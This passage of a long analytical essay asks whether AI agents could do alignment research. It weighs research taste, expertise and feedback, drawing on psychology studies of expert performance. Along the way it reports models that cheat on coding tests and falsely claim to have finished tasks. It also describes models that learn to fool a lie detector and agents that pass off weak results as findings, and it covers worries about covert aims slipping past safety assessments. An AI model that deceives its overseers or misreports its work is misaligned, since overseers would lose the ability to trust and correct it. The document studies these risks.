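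The way taste goes out of date may also favour AI. In a discussion with Sourbut, another commenter pointed out that if old experience counts for little, human experts have much less relevant experience than their total years of work, while an AI system can learn from all its copies. The low value of old experience might also explain Habryka's impression that people with twenty years in an industry are hardly better than people with four. Sourbut answered that people also learn from their colleagues, though some knowledge is lost along the way, and that they probably pass on a good deal within one laboratory.

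Developers may be able to train research taste directly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, reported early signs of scientific taste in an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that an organisation called Inherent had trained further to work as a scientist. If this kind of training carries over to alignment, a model would not need a career to acquire judgement. But it would still acquire that judgement through training on research, as the accumulation view requires.

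Anyone who relies on this reply gives up the strongest claim for general ability, that a clever system can do without expertise, and claims only that it can acquire expertise sooner. How much sooner depends on the supply of experiments as well as the number of copies. If each experiment takes 100 hours on one chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips can finish 240 a day, whether there are a hundred copies or a million. Many alignment experiments use small models and little compute, so experience with those could build up very fast. Experiments on the largest models need far more compute, so experience with those would build up slowly. For some conceptual questions there may be no experiment to run at all, and adding copies would not produce more results to learn from.

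## The case that feedback matters more than either

People can spend years in a field and learn little if they rarely find out when they were wrong. The best-known statement of this view is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Gary Klein, who studied the firefighters, had spent much of his career on the successes of expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman much of his on its failures. They report that after several years of discussion they largely agreed about when to trust such intuition.

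### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, which supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular, meaning that observable cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and if the person has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Talented people learn faster, but they still need both conditions.

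Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that they could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses could not say how. The researchers identified the cues by asking about particular cases, and created a programme to teach them to new nurses. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature. This was tacit knowledge like that of Collins's laser builders, and the nurses could acquire it because they soon learned whether each baby was ill.

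Long-range political events are not regular enough for experts to learn to forecast them. Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. His superforecasters' success does not contradict this, because they were forecasting at a range of only 300 days. Feedback can also mislead. One early-twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback *wicked*.

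A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among chess masters, test pilots, mathematicians and livestock judges, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Many people in the second group are clever. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under conditions that can be specified.

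A person's confidence doesn't indicate whether the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### Whether alignment research meets the conditions

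Most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The same is probably true of alignment researchers. Someone who trains small models finds out within hours or days whether a change worked, and after a few hundred such experiments should have good hunches about the next one.

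Researchers have little feedback on whether a method that makes today's models honest will also work on far more capable ones. They have seen only a few generations of capable models, and nobody has seen any method succeed or fail on a superintelligence. It also isn't clear that the environment is regular, because a cue that indicates honesty in one generation may mean nothing in the next. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters who had never dealt with a skyscraper whose steel supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

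Some of the feedback may also be misleading. Suppose researchers train a model to avoid setting off a lie detector. The number of alarms will fall whether the model lies less or learns to lie in ways the detector misses, and the researchers will become more confident in either case.

So human experts may lack expertise on the questions that matter most for advanced AI. Their disagreements fit this suspicion. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike wrote that the alignment community largely disagrees about whether particular conceptual work is real progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. Leike wants researchers to set themselves measurable goals that they can improve on step by step, but Yudkowsky complains that researchers already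 choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

If the experts' judgement is unreliable, it is also a poor standard for judging AI. A model that shared the experts' mistakes would score well on Baig and colleagues' TASTE test. Agreement with experts would be better evidence of good judgement on questions where they get quick feedback.

A model might even improve on the experts it imitates. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, and the formula was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician it imitated. People judge the same case differently on different days, and a formula removes that inconsistency. An AI system trained on alignment researchers' choices might do the same, but it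 would keep any bias the researchers share. Goldberg could tell that his formulas were more accurate only because he had independent diagnoses to compare them with.

### What a proven genius would lack

Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to outsiders. He says that people with impressive achievements in fields with tight feedback might not do equally good work without it. He adds that they chose fields where others could easily see their talent, and that whatever ability alignment needs is rare, so most of them probably lack it. He thinks paying them $5 million each would not produce great alignment research, because neither they nor their funders would know where the real difficulties were or be able to tell good work from bad.

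The mathematician Terence Tao is a common example in this debate. Few people doubt his general ability, and he could read the alignment literature quickly. People who think general ability is enough would expect him to contribute soon, while people who think expertise has to accumulate would expect him to need some years of working on models first. On the feedback view, he would lack outside correction. He has had decades of it in mathematics, where somebody can point to the gap in a proof that fails. If he proposed a definition of honesty for AI systems, he could prove theorems about it, but he could not prove that it captured what people need from an honest system.

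This suggests dividing the work. Wherever researchers can state an alignment problem as mathematics, neither Tao nor a good AI system would be at a disadvantage. Leike gives a theorem-proving engine as an example of a fairly safe AI system that would speed up such research, because a program can check every proof. Choosing the right formal statement would still require judgement.

Yudkowsky offers no evidence that great mathematicians or physicists do worse when feedback is poor. He concedes that very talented people, especially young ones, have better chances than most if they are interested and have done the reading. He also writes that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. That claim is hard to reconcile with a very pessimistic view of outsiders.

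He implies that he can tell good alignment work from bad where funders cannot, but he has no more experience than they do of seeing whether a superintelligence turns out safe. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, his confidence is therefore not evidence that he is right. He does say that some of his analysis is certain to be mistaken.

### AI on tasks that nobody can score automatically

AI systems may have a similar weakness, because training works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

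Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits to answer each question and write a paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But when those researchers reviewed the agents' papers, they scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

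The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, though they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

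During the work, the agents sent drafts for feedback to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So criticism is of little use to a researcher who has not learned how to act on it, and an agent can hardly learn this from training on tasks where it only has to try again for a higher score.

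Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and they had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. A single experiment cannot show that a gap is growing. However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

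### How much taste is worth

The value of research taste depends on the tests available. Suppose that one idea in 500 is good, that taste raises this to one in 20, and that testing an idea takes half an hour on one GPU. A researcher without taste would need about 250 GPU-hours to find a good idea, and one with taste about 10. At a few dollars per GPU-hour, the difference costs less than a day of a researcher's pay, so taste is hardly worth having in this case.

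Now suppose the test catches every good idea but also passes 5% of bad ones. Of 500 ideas chosen without taste, it will pass the one good idea and about 25 bad ones, so about 4% of the ideas that pass are good. Of 20 ideas chosen with taste, it will pass the good one and, on average, about one bad one, so about 51% of those that pass are good.

A second test can make up for much of the difference. If it also passes 5% of bad ideas, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will reject nearly all of the 25 bad ideas that passed the first. Running it on all 26 ideas that passed takes only 13 more GPU-hours.

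| | Without taste | With taste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of ideas that are good | 0.2% | 5% |
| GPU time to find one, at half an hour per test | 250 hours | 10 hours |
| Share of passing ideas that are good | 4% | 51% |
| The same after a second, independent test | 44% | 95% |
| GPU time to find one, at three weeks per test | 29 years | 14 months |

But if both tests make the same mistakes, the second leaves the share at 4%. For example, two honesty tests that rely on a model's self-reports may well pass the same dishonest model.

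If each test takes three weeks, a company with 500 spare GPUs could try all 500 ideas at once and have the results in three weeks. But a researcher who needs each result before thinking of the next idea would have to wait 29 years. And no company could run 500 tests if each required training a model of the largest size. In such cases, research taste is very valuable, and so is a small experiment that predicts the result of the large one.

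Where no test exists, trying more ideas doesn't help, because nobody can pick out the good one. A researcher with taste would still be right one time in 20, and one without it one time in 500, but nobody, including the researchers themselves, could tell which of them had it. If taste comes from seeing how experiments turn out, it is also hardest to develop in areas without a test, which is where it would be most useful.

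### Why errors might survive in automated research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem could defeat automated alignment research even if no agent is secretly working against its developers. The agents help produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be covertly pursuing its own aims. That assessment could look convincing but be wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues start from the claim that nobody can measure safety directly and someone must judge how much each substitute test reveals. This is the strongest part of their argument. It applies equally to human researchers and does not depend on how AI systems work. Researchers trying to make a model more capable don't have this problem, because they can train it, check its score and try again. But the problem is partly a matter of degree. Released models misbehave in minor ways, and Bowkis and colleagues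 accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. The problem becomes serious if later models fail in new ways or hide their failures.

The next claim is that evidence is hard to combine when its errors are correlated, as in the example of ten papers that rest on one assumption. Human reviewers also share biases, and copies of one agent share the same training. These correlations can change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once. A single decisive experiment would avoid the problem, but nobody has one. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would only mean trusting its judgement about importance.

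Human researchers already face both difficulties. The claim specific to automation is that people will find errors in AI-produced research harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons:

- Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not look for them.
- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
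- The methods needed for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

Each reason is plausible, but nobody has measured whether AI-written alignment papers contain more undetected errors than human ones. People also write papers to please reviewers, though perhaps less successfully than models do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that models cheat and misreport their work, but they include only the cases that developers caught. Automation also has some advantages for reviewers, because an agent can leave a complete record of its work, and a developer can have it repeat a project twenty times or give the same question to another company's model.

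The argument's last step is that alignment researchers cannot rely on correcting their mistakes afterwards. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they had decades to correct the mistake through later experiments and theory. If an overoptimistic assessment leads a company to release a dangerous model, there may be no time to correct the assessment. The strength of this step depends on how suddenly things go wrong. A mistaken assessment might first show up as a minor incident if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and companies release it gradually, but there will be no such warning if a model behaves well until it is able to do great harm.

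### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike responds to such worries by arguing that people can recognise good alignment research without being able to produce it. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare smartphones they could never build. If this holds for alignment, a few researchers could let AI systems produce the work and spend their own time checking it. He adds that if it doesn't hold, human-led research is in trouble too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked.

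His evidence from research itself is an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. Writing such a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite the NeurIPS experiments as evidence that peer review is unreliable, since about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

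Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Committees that chose at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections, so 77% is better than chance, but not by much. Each committee accepts half of the 23% of papers they disagree on. That half is 11.5% of all papers, or 46% of the papers that committee accepts. Reviewers can evidently judge something about a paper in twelve hours, but their agreement is about which papers belong at the conference, which may not be the same as which papers are correct.

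A commenter on an earlier post by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that training an AI system to produce proposals that look good to reviewers also rewards proposals that fool them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. One reply was that the size of the problem depends on the subject. In mathematics, checking work is far easier than producing it, while in some other subjects everything depends on complicated judgements, and alignment seems to lie somewhere in between. The objector answered that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields define precisely what they study, but that alignment does not yet have precise definitions of its central concepts.

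Another commenter made the same point using the history of cryptography. Once people know which attacks to worry about, they can check a new cipher fairly easily, but learning about those attacks took much longer than designing AES, a widely used cipher. The commenter guessed that the design took perhaps a tenth as much effort. If this is right, checking becomes easy only after a field has spent years learning how to do it, and alignment is still at an early stage.

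In the discussion, Leike gave up the strongest form of his claim. He doubted that people could reliably reject bad proposals without help, but said that missing good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones because more computing power can make up for the misses. The example supports this. A stricter test might miss half of the good ideas but pass only 0.5% of the bad ones. Finding a good idea without taste would then take 500 GPU-hours instead of 250, but the share of passing ideas that are good would rise from 4% to 17%.

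Leike still claims that people with AI assistance are better at checking proposals than at producing them. There is some evidence that AI assistance helps with checking. In one experiment at OpenAI, a model that wrote critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, though Leike notes that the task was not hard for people. He also concedes that checking may be much harder when someone has designed the work to deceive, or when the checker cannot safely run the code.

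Bowkis and colleagues doubt that assistance will be enough. Most schemes for assisted checking break a hard question into easier parts for people to judge. Some parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how well results from a small model apply to a large one. The schemes also have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

They propose testing Leike's claim on questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot. If non-experts with AI assistance reach the experts' answers, even when the AI system is trying to mislead them, the claim becomes more credible. Researchers could run the same test on finished projects too recent to be in the models' training data. These tests require a known answer, so they can cover only the parts of alignment research where human experts have real expertise or where results have since settled the question.

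## How much of human expert performance is ability, and how much is practice and knowledge

The three views lead to different predictions about people. If general ability is enough, clever newcomers should soon match experienced colleagues. If expertise has to accumulate, knowledge and practice should predict performance better than intelligence does. If feedback matters most, practice should help more in fields where people quickly find out how they did. Psychologists have a lot of evidence on these points, mostly from ordinary jobs, music and games.

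Most of their results are correlations. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one rises exactly in step with the other. Squaring it gives the share of the variation among people in one thing that is associated with variation in the other, so a correlation of .5 corresponds to 25%.

### Ability and experience at work

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarises 85 years of research on how well hiring tests predict job performance, which researchers usually measured by supervisors' ratings. Its estimates for general mental ability come from a study of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation between ability and performance was .23 in completely unskilled jobs, .51 in jobs of medium complexity, and .58 in professional and managerial jobs.

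Years of experience correlated only .18 with performance. Among people with no more than five years in the job, the correlation was .33 for supervisors' ratings and .47 for work samples, which are tests in which people carry out part of the job. In these mid-level jobs, people improved steadily for about five years and very little after that, while ability continued to predict performance. This fits Habryka's impression that experience beyond the first few years adds little.

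The correlation of .51 is an estimate that the psychologist John Hunter reached by correcting the average in the original studies, .28, twice. He first corrected for unreliable ratings. He assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at .60, and divided .28 by the square root of .60 to get .36. He then corrected for the fact that the studies included only people who already had the job, which raised the figure to .51.

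### Why studying only the selected hides the effect of ability

Suppose 25 people each have an ability score and a practice score, both from 1 to 5, with one person for every combination. Performance is the sum of the two scores. Ability and practice are uncorrelated in this group, and each correlates with performance at .71.

An employer now hires everyone whose performance is at least 8. Six people qualify:

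| Ability | Practice | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

Among these six, the correlation between ability and performance is only .50. An extra point of ability still adds a point to performance, but ability varies less because the employer hired nobody with an ability score of 1 or 2. The one employee with an ability score of 3 was hired only because he or she had the maximum practice score. Ability and practice, which were unrelated among the 25, have a correlation of −.50 among the six. A psychologist who studied only the employees would underestimate the value of ability, and might wrongly conclude that people with more ability generally practice less.

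Psychologists call the first effect *restriction of range*. They agree that it happens, but disagree about how large it was in the studies Hunter used.

### The dispute over the correction

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that Hunter's second correction was far too large. If an employer hires the half of applicants who score highest on an ability test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among applicants. But in the studies Hunter used, researchers mostly gave the test to existing employees, whom employers had chosen in other ways, such as by interview.

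Selection by interview narrows the range of ability only to the extent that interview results correlate with ability. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were about .50. At that level, the spread of ability among employees would still be at least 90% of the spread among applicants, as long as employers hired more than about one applicant in ten. Hunter's correction assumed that employees' spread was only two-thirds of applicants'. That would require a correlation of at least .80 between the ability test and whatever employers had used to hire people.

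Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the second correction. After adding newer and European studies, they estimated the correlation between ability and performance at .31. Several other estimates fell too, but the estimate for job knowledge tests fell less.

| Predictor of job performance | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 |
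| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 |
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .19 |

Ability now accounts for about 10% of the differences in performance instead of 26%, and ranks below knowledge of the job, but its effect is still large enough to matter. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation of output among managers and professionals, a measure of how widely it varies, at 48% of the average. Someone one standard deviation above average in ability (higher than about five people in six) would therefore produce about 15% more than average if the correlation between ability and performance is .31, and 24% more if it is .51.

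Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged the reasons for leaving the figures from existing employees uncorrected in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) went on to draw conclusions for hiring that critics called premature. The critics also objected that the new estimate combines jobs of every level of complexity, while the .51 was for jobs of medium complexity.

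The complaint about complexity matters here because research is complex work. Undoing only Hunter's second correction lowers his estimate for professional and managerial jobs from .58 to about .43, so a range of .3 to .45 seems reasonable for such jobs. This range describes differences among applicants for the same kind of job. Applicants for research posts have already passed years of exams, so ability probably has a larger effect across the whole population.

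Supervisors' ratings are a weak point in this evidence. Sackett and colleagues cite a finding that agreement between supervisors falls from .60 in simple jobs to .48 in complex ones. Judging who does complex work well is itself a fuzzy task, and nobody can correct for a mistake that all the supervisors share.

### How ability leads to performance

Ability could help people learn a job, or it could help them solve problems that their knowledge does not cover. Only the second would let ability substitute for expertise.

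Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, used data from four studies with a total of 1,474 people to separate the effects of ability and experience. They used *path analysis*, a method in which researchers assume what causes what and then estimate how much of an effect follows each causal route. Schmidt and Hunter later reported, in a summary of this research, that ability affects performance mainly through job knowledge, because more able employees learn the job faster and learn more of it.

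In jobs without supervisory duties, the direct effect of ability was about 20% as large as its effect through knowledge, so about five-sixths of the total effect came through knowledge. In supervisory jobs, the direct effect was about 50% as large, so about two-thirds came through knowledge. This may be because supervisors more often face problems that nobody has taught them to solve. If so, the direct effect might be larger still in research, but these studies did not measure it there.

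Experience also works mainly through knowledge. Its direct effect was about 30% as large as its effect through knowledge, so a little under a quarter of its benefit came from something the knowledge tests did not measure. Some of that may be tacit knowledge, but it could also be practised speed.

A laboratory study supports the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a written test of job knowledge, then ran a simulated truck dispatching office on a computer. Knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and accounted for the effect of ability.

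These results are the best human evidence that general ability can't replace expertise. They also support the view that ability helps people acquire expertise faster. But the percentages make ability and knowledge look more separate than they are. Scores on knowledge tests correlate at .48 with scores on ability tests, so a knowledge test partly measures ability. Path analysis also can't confirm the causal order it assumes.

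### How much practice explains

Anders Ericsson contributed most to the case for practice. He measured experts' performance on standard tasks instead of relying on reputation or credentials (Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing, 2016). In 1993, Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violin students in Berlin. By age 18, the best students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the next best for about 5,300, and students training to be music teachers for about 3,400.

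The study could not show that the hours of practice caused the difference in skill. A child who improves quickly may enjoy practising more, and teachers may give more attention to a promising pupil. The study also compared only students who had got into a music academy, so it shows little about people who practised hard and failed to get in.

In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the results of 88 studies of practice. Practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance in games, a fifth in music and sport, a twentieth in education, and 1% or less in professions. Ericsson replied that many of the activities they counted were not *deliberate practice*, which he had defined as exercises that a teacher designs to improve a particular weakness, with immediate feedback and the chance to try again.

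His reply weakens the claim that practice explains little, but it also limits the claim that practice works to practice with good feedback. If he is right, hours on the job are a poor measure of expertise wherever feedback is scarce. The differences between fields fit this, since musicians hear a wrong note at once, while many professionals never learn how their decisions turned out. But the differences could also come from measurement error, which makes any cause look weaker, because professional performance is harder to measure than chess skill.

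A few studies have measured general ability and either practice or knowledge in the same people. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes one in which pianists sight-read music. Hours of deliberate practice accounted for 45% of the differences in their performance, and working memory for another 7.4%. Among 155 students who played poker, knowledge of the game accounted for about 36% of the differences in skill, and working memory for another 7%.

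Practice and knowledge therefore counted for five or six times as much as working memory. But working memory helped people with a lot of practice or knowledge about as much as it helped people with little. If expertise made ability unnecessary, working memory should have helped the more expert people less.

### Chess and Go

Chess ratings measure skill better than supervisors do, so chess should show more clearly whether ability still matters among experts. Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of .22 between cognitive ability and chess skill. Measures of chess knowledge usually correlate much more strongly with skill, and Hambrick and colleagues cite one with a correlation of .68.

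The correlation between fluid intelligence and skill was .33 among unranked players and .10 among ranked ones. This difference may not mean that knowledge replaces ability as players improve, because nearly all the unranked players were young people, nearly all the ranked ones were adults, and researchers measured the two groups' skill in different ways. Ranked players are also a selected group, like the six employees in the example, so one would expect a smaller correlation among them even if ability mattered just as much.

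*The Joint Influence of Intelligence and Practice on Skill Development Throughout the Life Span* (Vaci et al., 2019) followed chess players with different intelligence scores over their careers and found that the more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. Ability and practice therefore multiply each other's effects to some extent, so there is no single answer to what percentage of skill comes from each.

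A study of 263 players of the board game Go suggests that ability helps experts choose moves in positions set by researchers more than it helps them rise in rank. Fluid intelligence had a correlation of .27 with how well players chose these moves. The correlation was .21 for beginners, .33 for intermediate players, .27 for experts and .18 for professionals, but these differences were small enough to be chance. Fluid intelligence had almost no correlation with rank within the beginner, intermediate and expert groups.

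Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the set positions were new to the players, whereas skilled players can steer towards familiar ones in a real game. If that is right, general ability matters more when experts cannot avoid unfamiliar problems. Alignment researchers often cannot avoid them, because each generation of models may behave in new ways.

*Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier studies and found that chess players also score higher on cognitive tests than people who do not play. Playing chess may improve scores, but clever people may also be more likely to take up chess, or to keep playing because they win.

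### The very top

Sotala cites tenure figures as evidence that ability keeps helping even at the top. These figures come from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed people who scored in the top 1% as children.

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the differences between early and late success. It reviews data on 34,839 top performers in sport, chess, music, science and other fields. It reports that nearly 90% of the chess players who ranked in the world's top ten, either among under-14s or later as adults, did so at only one of those two stages. The figure for international athletes is about the same.

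This statistic understates how informative early performance is. It is the number of people in both groups as a share of everyone in at least one. In athletics, 18% of international juniors reached the same level as adults, and 28% of international adults had reached it as juniors, which gives an overlap of about 12%. Even if half of each group had also been in the other, the overlap would be only a third.

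Güllich and colleagues also estimate that the odds of reaching senior international level were 49 times as high for international juniors as for other young athletes. Most adult stars still come from the other group, because there are so few early stars. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally. At the rates above, 180 of those 1,000 will also compete internationally as adults, and so will about 460 of the other 99,000.

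Their comparison of high childhood ability with high earnings has a further problem. They find that the top 1% of children by cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. Since the second group is five times as large, the overlap could not exceed 20%, and it would be 0.8% if ability and earnings were unrelated. The reported 1% suggests a weak relation, but high pay is a poor measure of expertise, since a leading mathematician may earn less than an average banker.

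### Whether the best performers start slowly

More surprisingly, Güllich and colleagues claim in their review that the very best adults had been worse when young than adults just below them. Chess players ranked in the world's top three were on average 48 Elo points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points weaker at 14. This comparison involved only 24 players.

The evidence for the pattern in athletics comes from far more people. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes had. The world-class athletes had typically played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Across sport, science and music, the best performers had practised other disciplines more, by 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations.

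Several critics replied that selection could produce this pattern. The Marginal Revolution post *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) gave the example of short basketball players, who do well in the NBA. Height helps in basketball, so a short player needs exceptional skill to get into the league. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), called the negative relation "the mechanical consequence of selection".

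Güllich and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that restriction of range could not explain why the relation becomes negative. They are right about the simplest case, since selection in the 25-person example weakened the correlation between ability and performance but did not reverse it.

But selection can reverse a relation if an early advantage raises people's chances of being good more than their chances of being the best. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes are early stars, and that 100 of them become national-class and 10 become world-class. Of the other 99,000, 200 become national-class and 40 become world-class. An early star is then about 50 times as likely as anyone else to become national-class, and about 25 times as likely to become world-class. But among the adult elite, 10 of the 110 early stars (9%) are world-class, compared with 40 of the 240 others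 (17%), so someone who studied only the elite would conclude that early success was a disadvantage.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations and data from chess and athletics in which selection alone weakened or reversed such relations. The results depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. Güllich and colleagues therefore show that many of the best adults were not early specialists, but not that specialising later would make anyone better. They also note that many world-class adults practised their own discipline a great deal.

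### Whether skill carries over to other fields

If practice in other fields does help, one reason might be that skills carry over. Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied experience makes people better at learning. They also suggest that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them and less likely to get injured or burn out. Neither of these last two explanations involves skills carrying over.

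Experiments give little support to the idea that training in one field improves performance in distant ones. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of training in chess, music and working memory. The benefits for unrelated abilities shrank to almost nothing when studies compared the trainees with people who did a different new activity. The gains in other studies probably came from novelty or the trainees' expectations.

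In employment research, Schmidt and Hunter likewise report a correlation of .01 between the length of people's work experience and their performance in training programmes for new skills, so experienced workers learned the new material about as well as anyone else. Even within chess, Bilalić's study of openings found that skill carries over only partly from one opening to another.

People with high general ability tend to do well in many fields, but becoming an expert in one field does little to raise that ability. A brilliant physicist who moves into alignment research still has the ability that helped with physics and can use whatever methods the two fields share, but the years of practice in physics will probably help much less.

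### What carries over to AI

Correlations from human studies do not apply directly to language models, because they describe differences among people who are alike in most other ways. If every applicant for a job had memorised the same manual, knowing it would not correlate with performance, even if nobody could do the job without it. Similarly, a correlation of .31 does not mean that ability makes up a tenth of what a worker needs. No sample of employees includes anyone who has read as much as a language model or has had as little practice.

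The finding that ability improves performance mostly by helping people acquire knowledge is more useful, since an AI system might share that process. It suggests that a model with strong reasoning still needs to know a lot about alignment research. But training has already given models most of the written knowledge, which is also what job knowledge tests measure. Better reasoning would then help a model mainly to solve unfamiliar problems, or to learn things from its own experiments that nobody has written down. The human data provide little evidence about how large either benefit would be.

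The five-year figure for when the benefits of experience level off probably does not apply to alignment research. It came from mid-level jobs, where the same problems recur often enough for people to learn most of them. In alignment research, the problems may change before anyone has learned them all.

The evidence on transfer raises doubts about what "general ability" means for AI. Intelligence tests predict performance elsewhere partly because few people practise for them. People who practise one task rarely improve at very different ones, and developers train models heavily on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. A model could therefore score highly in mathematics, programming and science because it has learned each separately, and those scores would be weak evidence about its judgement in alignment research.

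On the other hand, no person has trained in thousands of fields at once. A model trained that way may learn methods common to many of them, which someone practising only chess or the violin has no reason to discover. In that case its skills could carry over between fields much better than a human expert's do, and its score on a benchmark in one field would help predict how well it works in another.

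## Whether scientific breakthroughs come from insiders or outsiders

Supervisors' ratings and chess ratings measure how well people usually perform. In research, one great discovery can matter more than a hundred forgettable papers. People who do worse on average might therefore still make more of the breakthroughs, but only if their results vary more than other people's or they try things nobody else would. People who work outside their own field are the obvious candidates, and studies of them seem to contradict one another.

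### The cost of changing subject

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers move from their own earlier work. For papers, it compared the journals a new paper cites with those its authors had cited before. A *pivot* of 0 means the mix of journals is the same, and 1 means there is no overlap. Of the papers published in 2020 with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. This penalty for larger pivots appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

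Hill and colleagues found a penalty even when outside events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new subjects, so the penalty probably doesn't arise only because researchers change subject when their work is going badly. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the paper said too little about the benefits of pivoting, and suggested that the rewards might come at a different time. *Bias against novelty in science* (2017) gives some support to that suggestion. Papers that cited new combinations of journals were slower to win recognition, but were more likely than other papers to end up among the top 1% by citations. Their citation counts also varied more.

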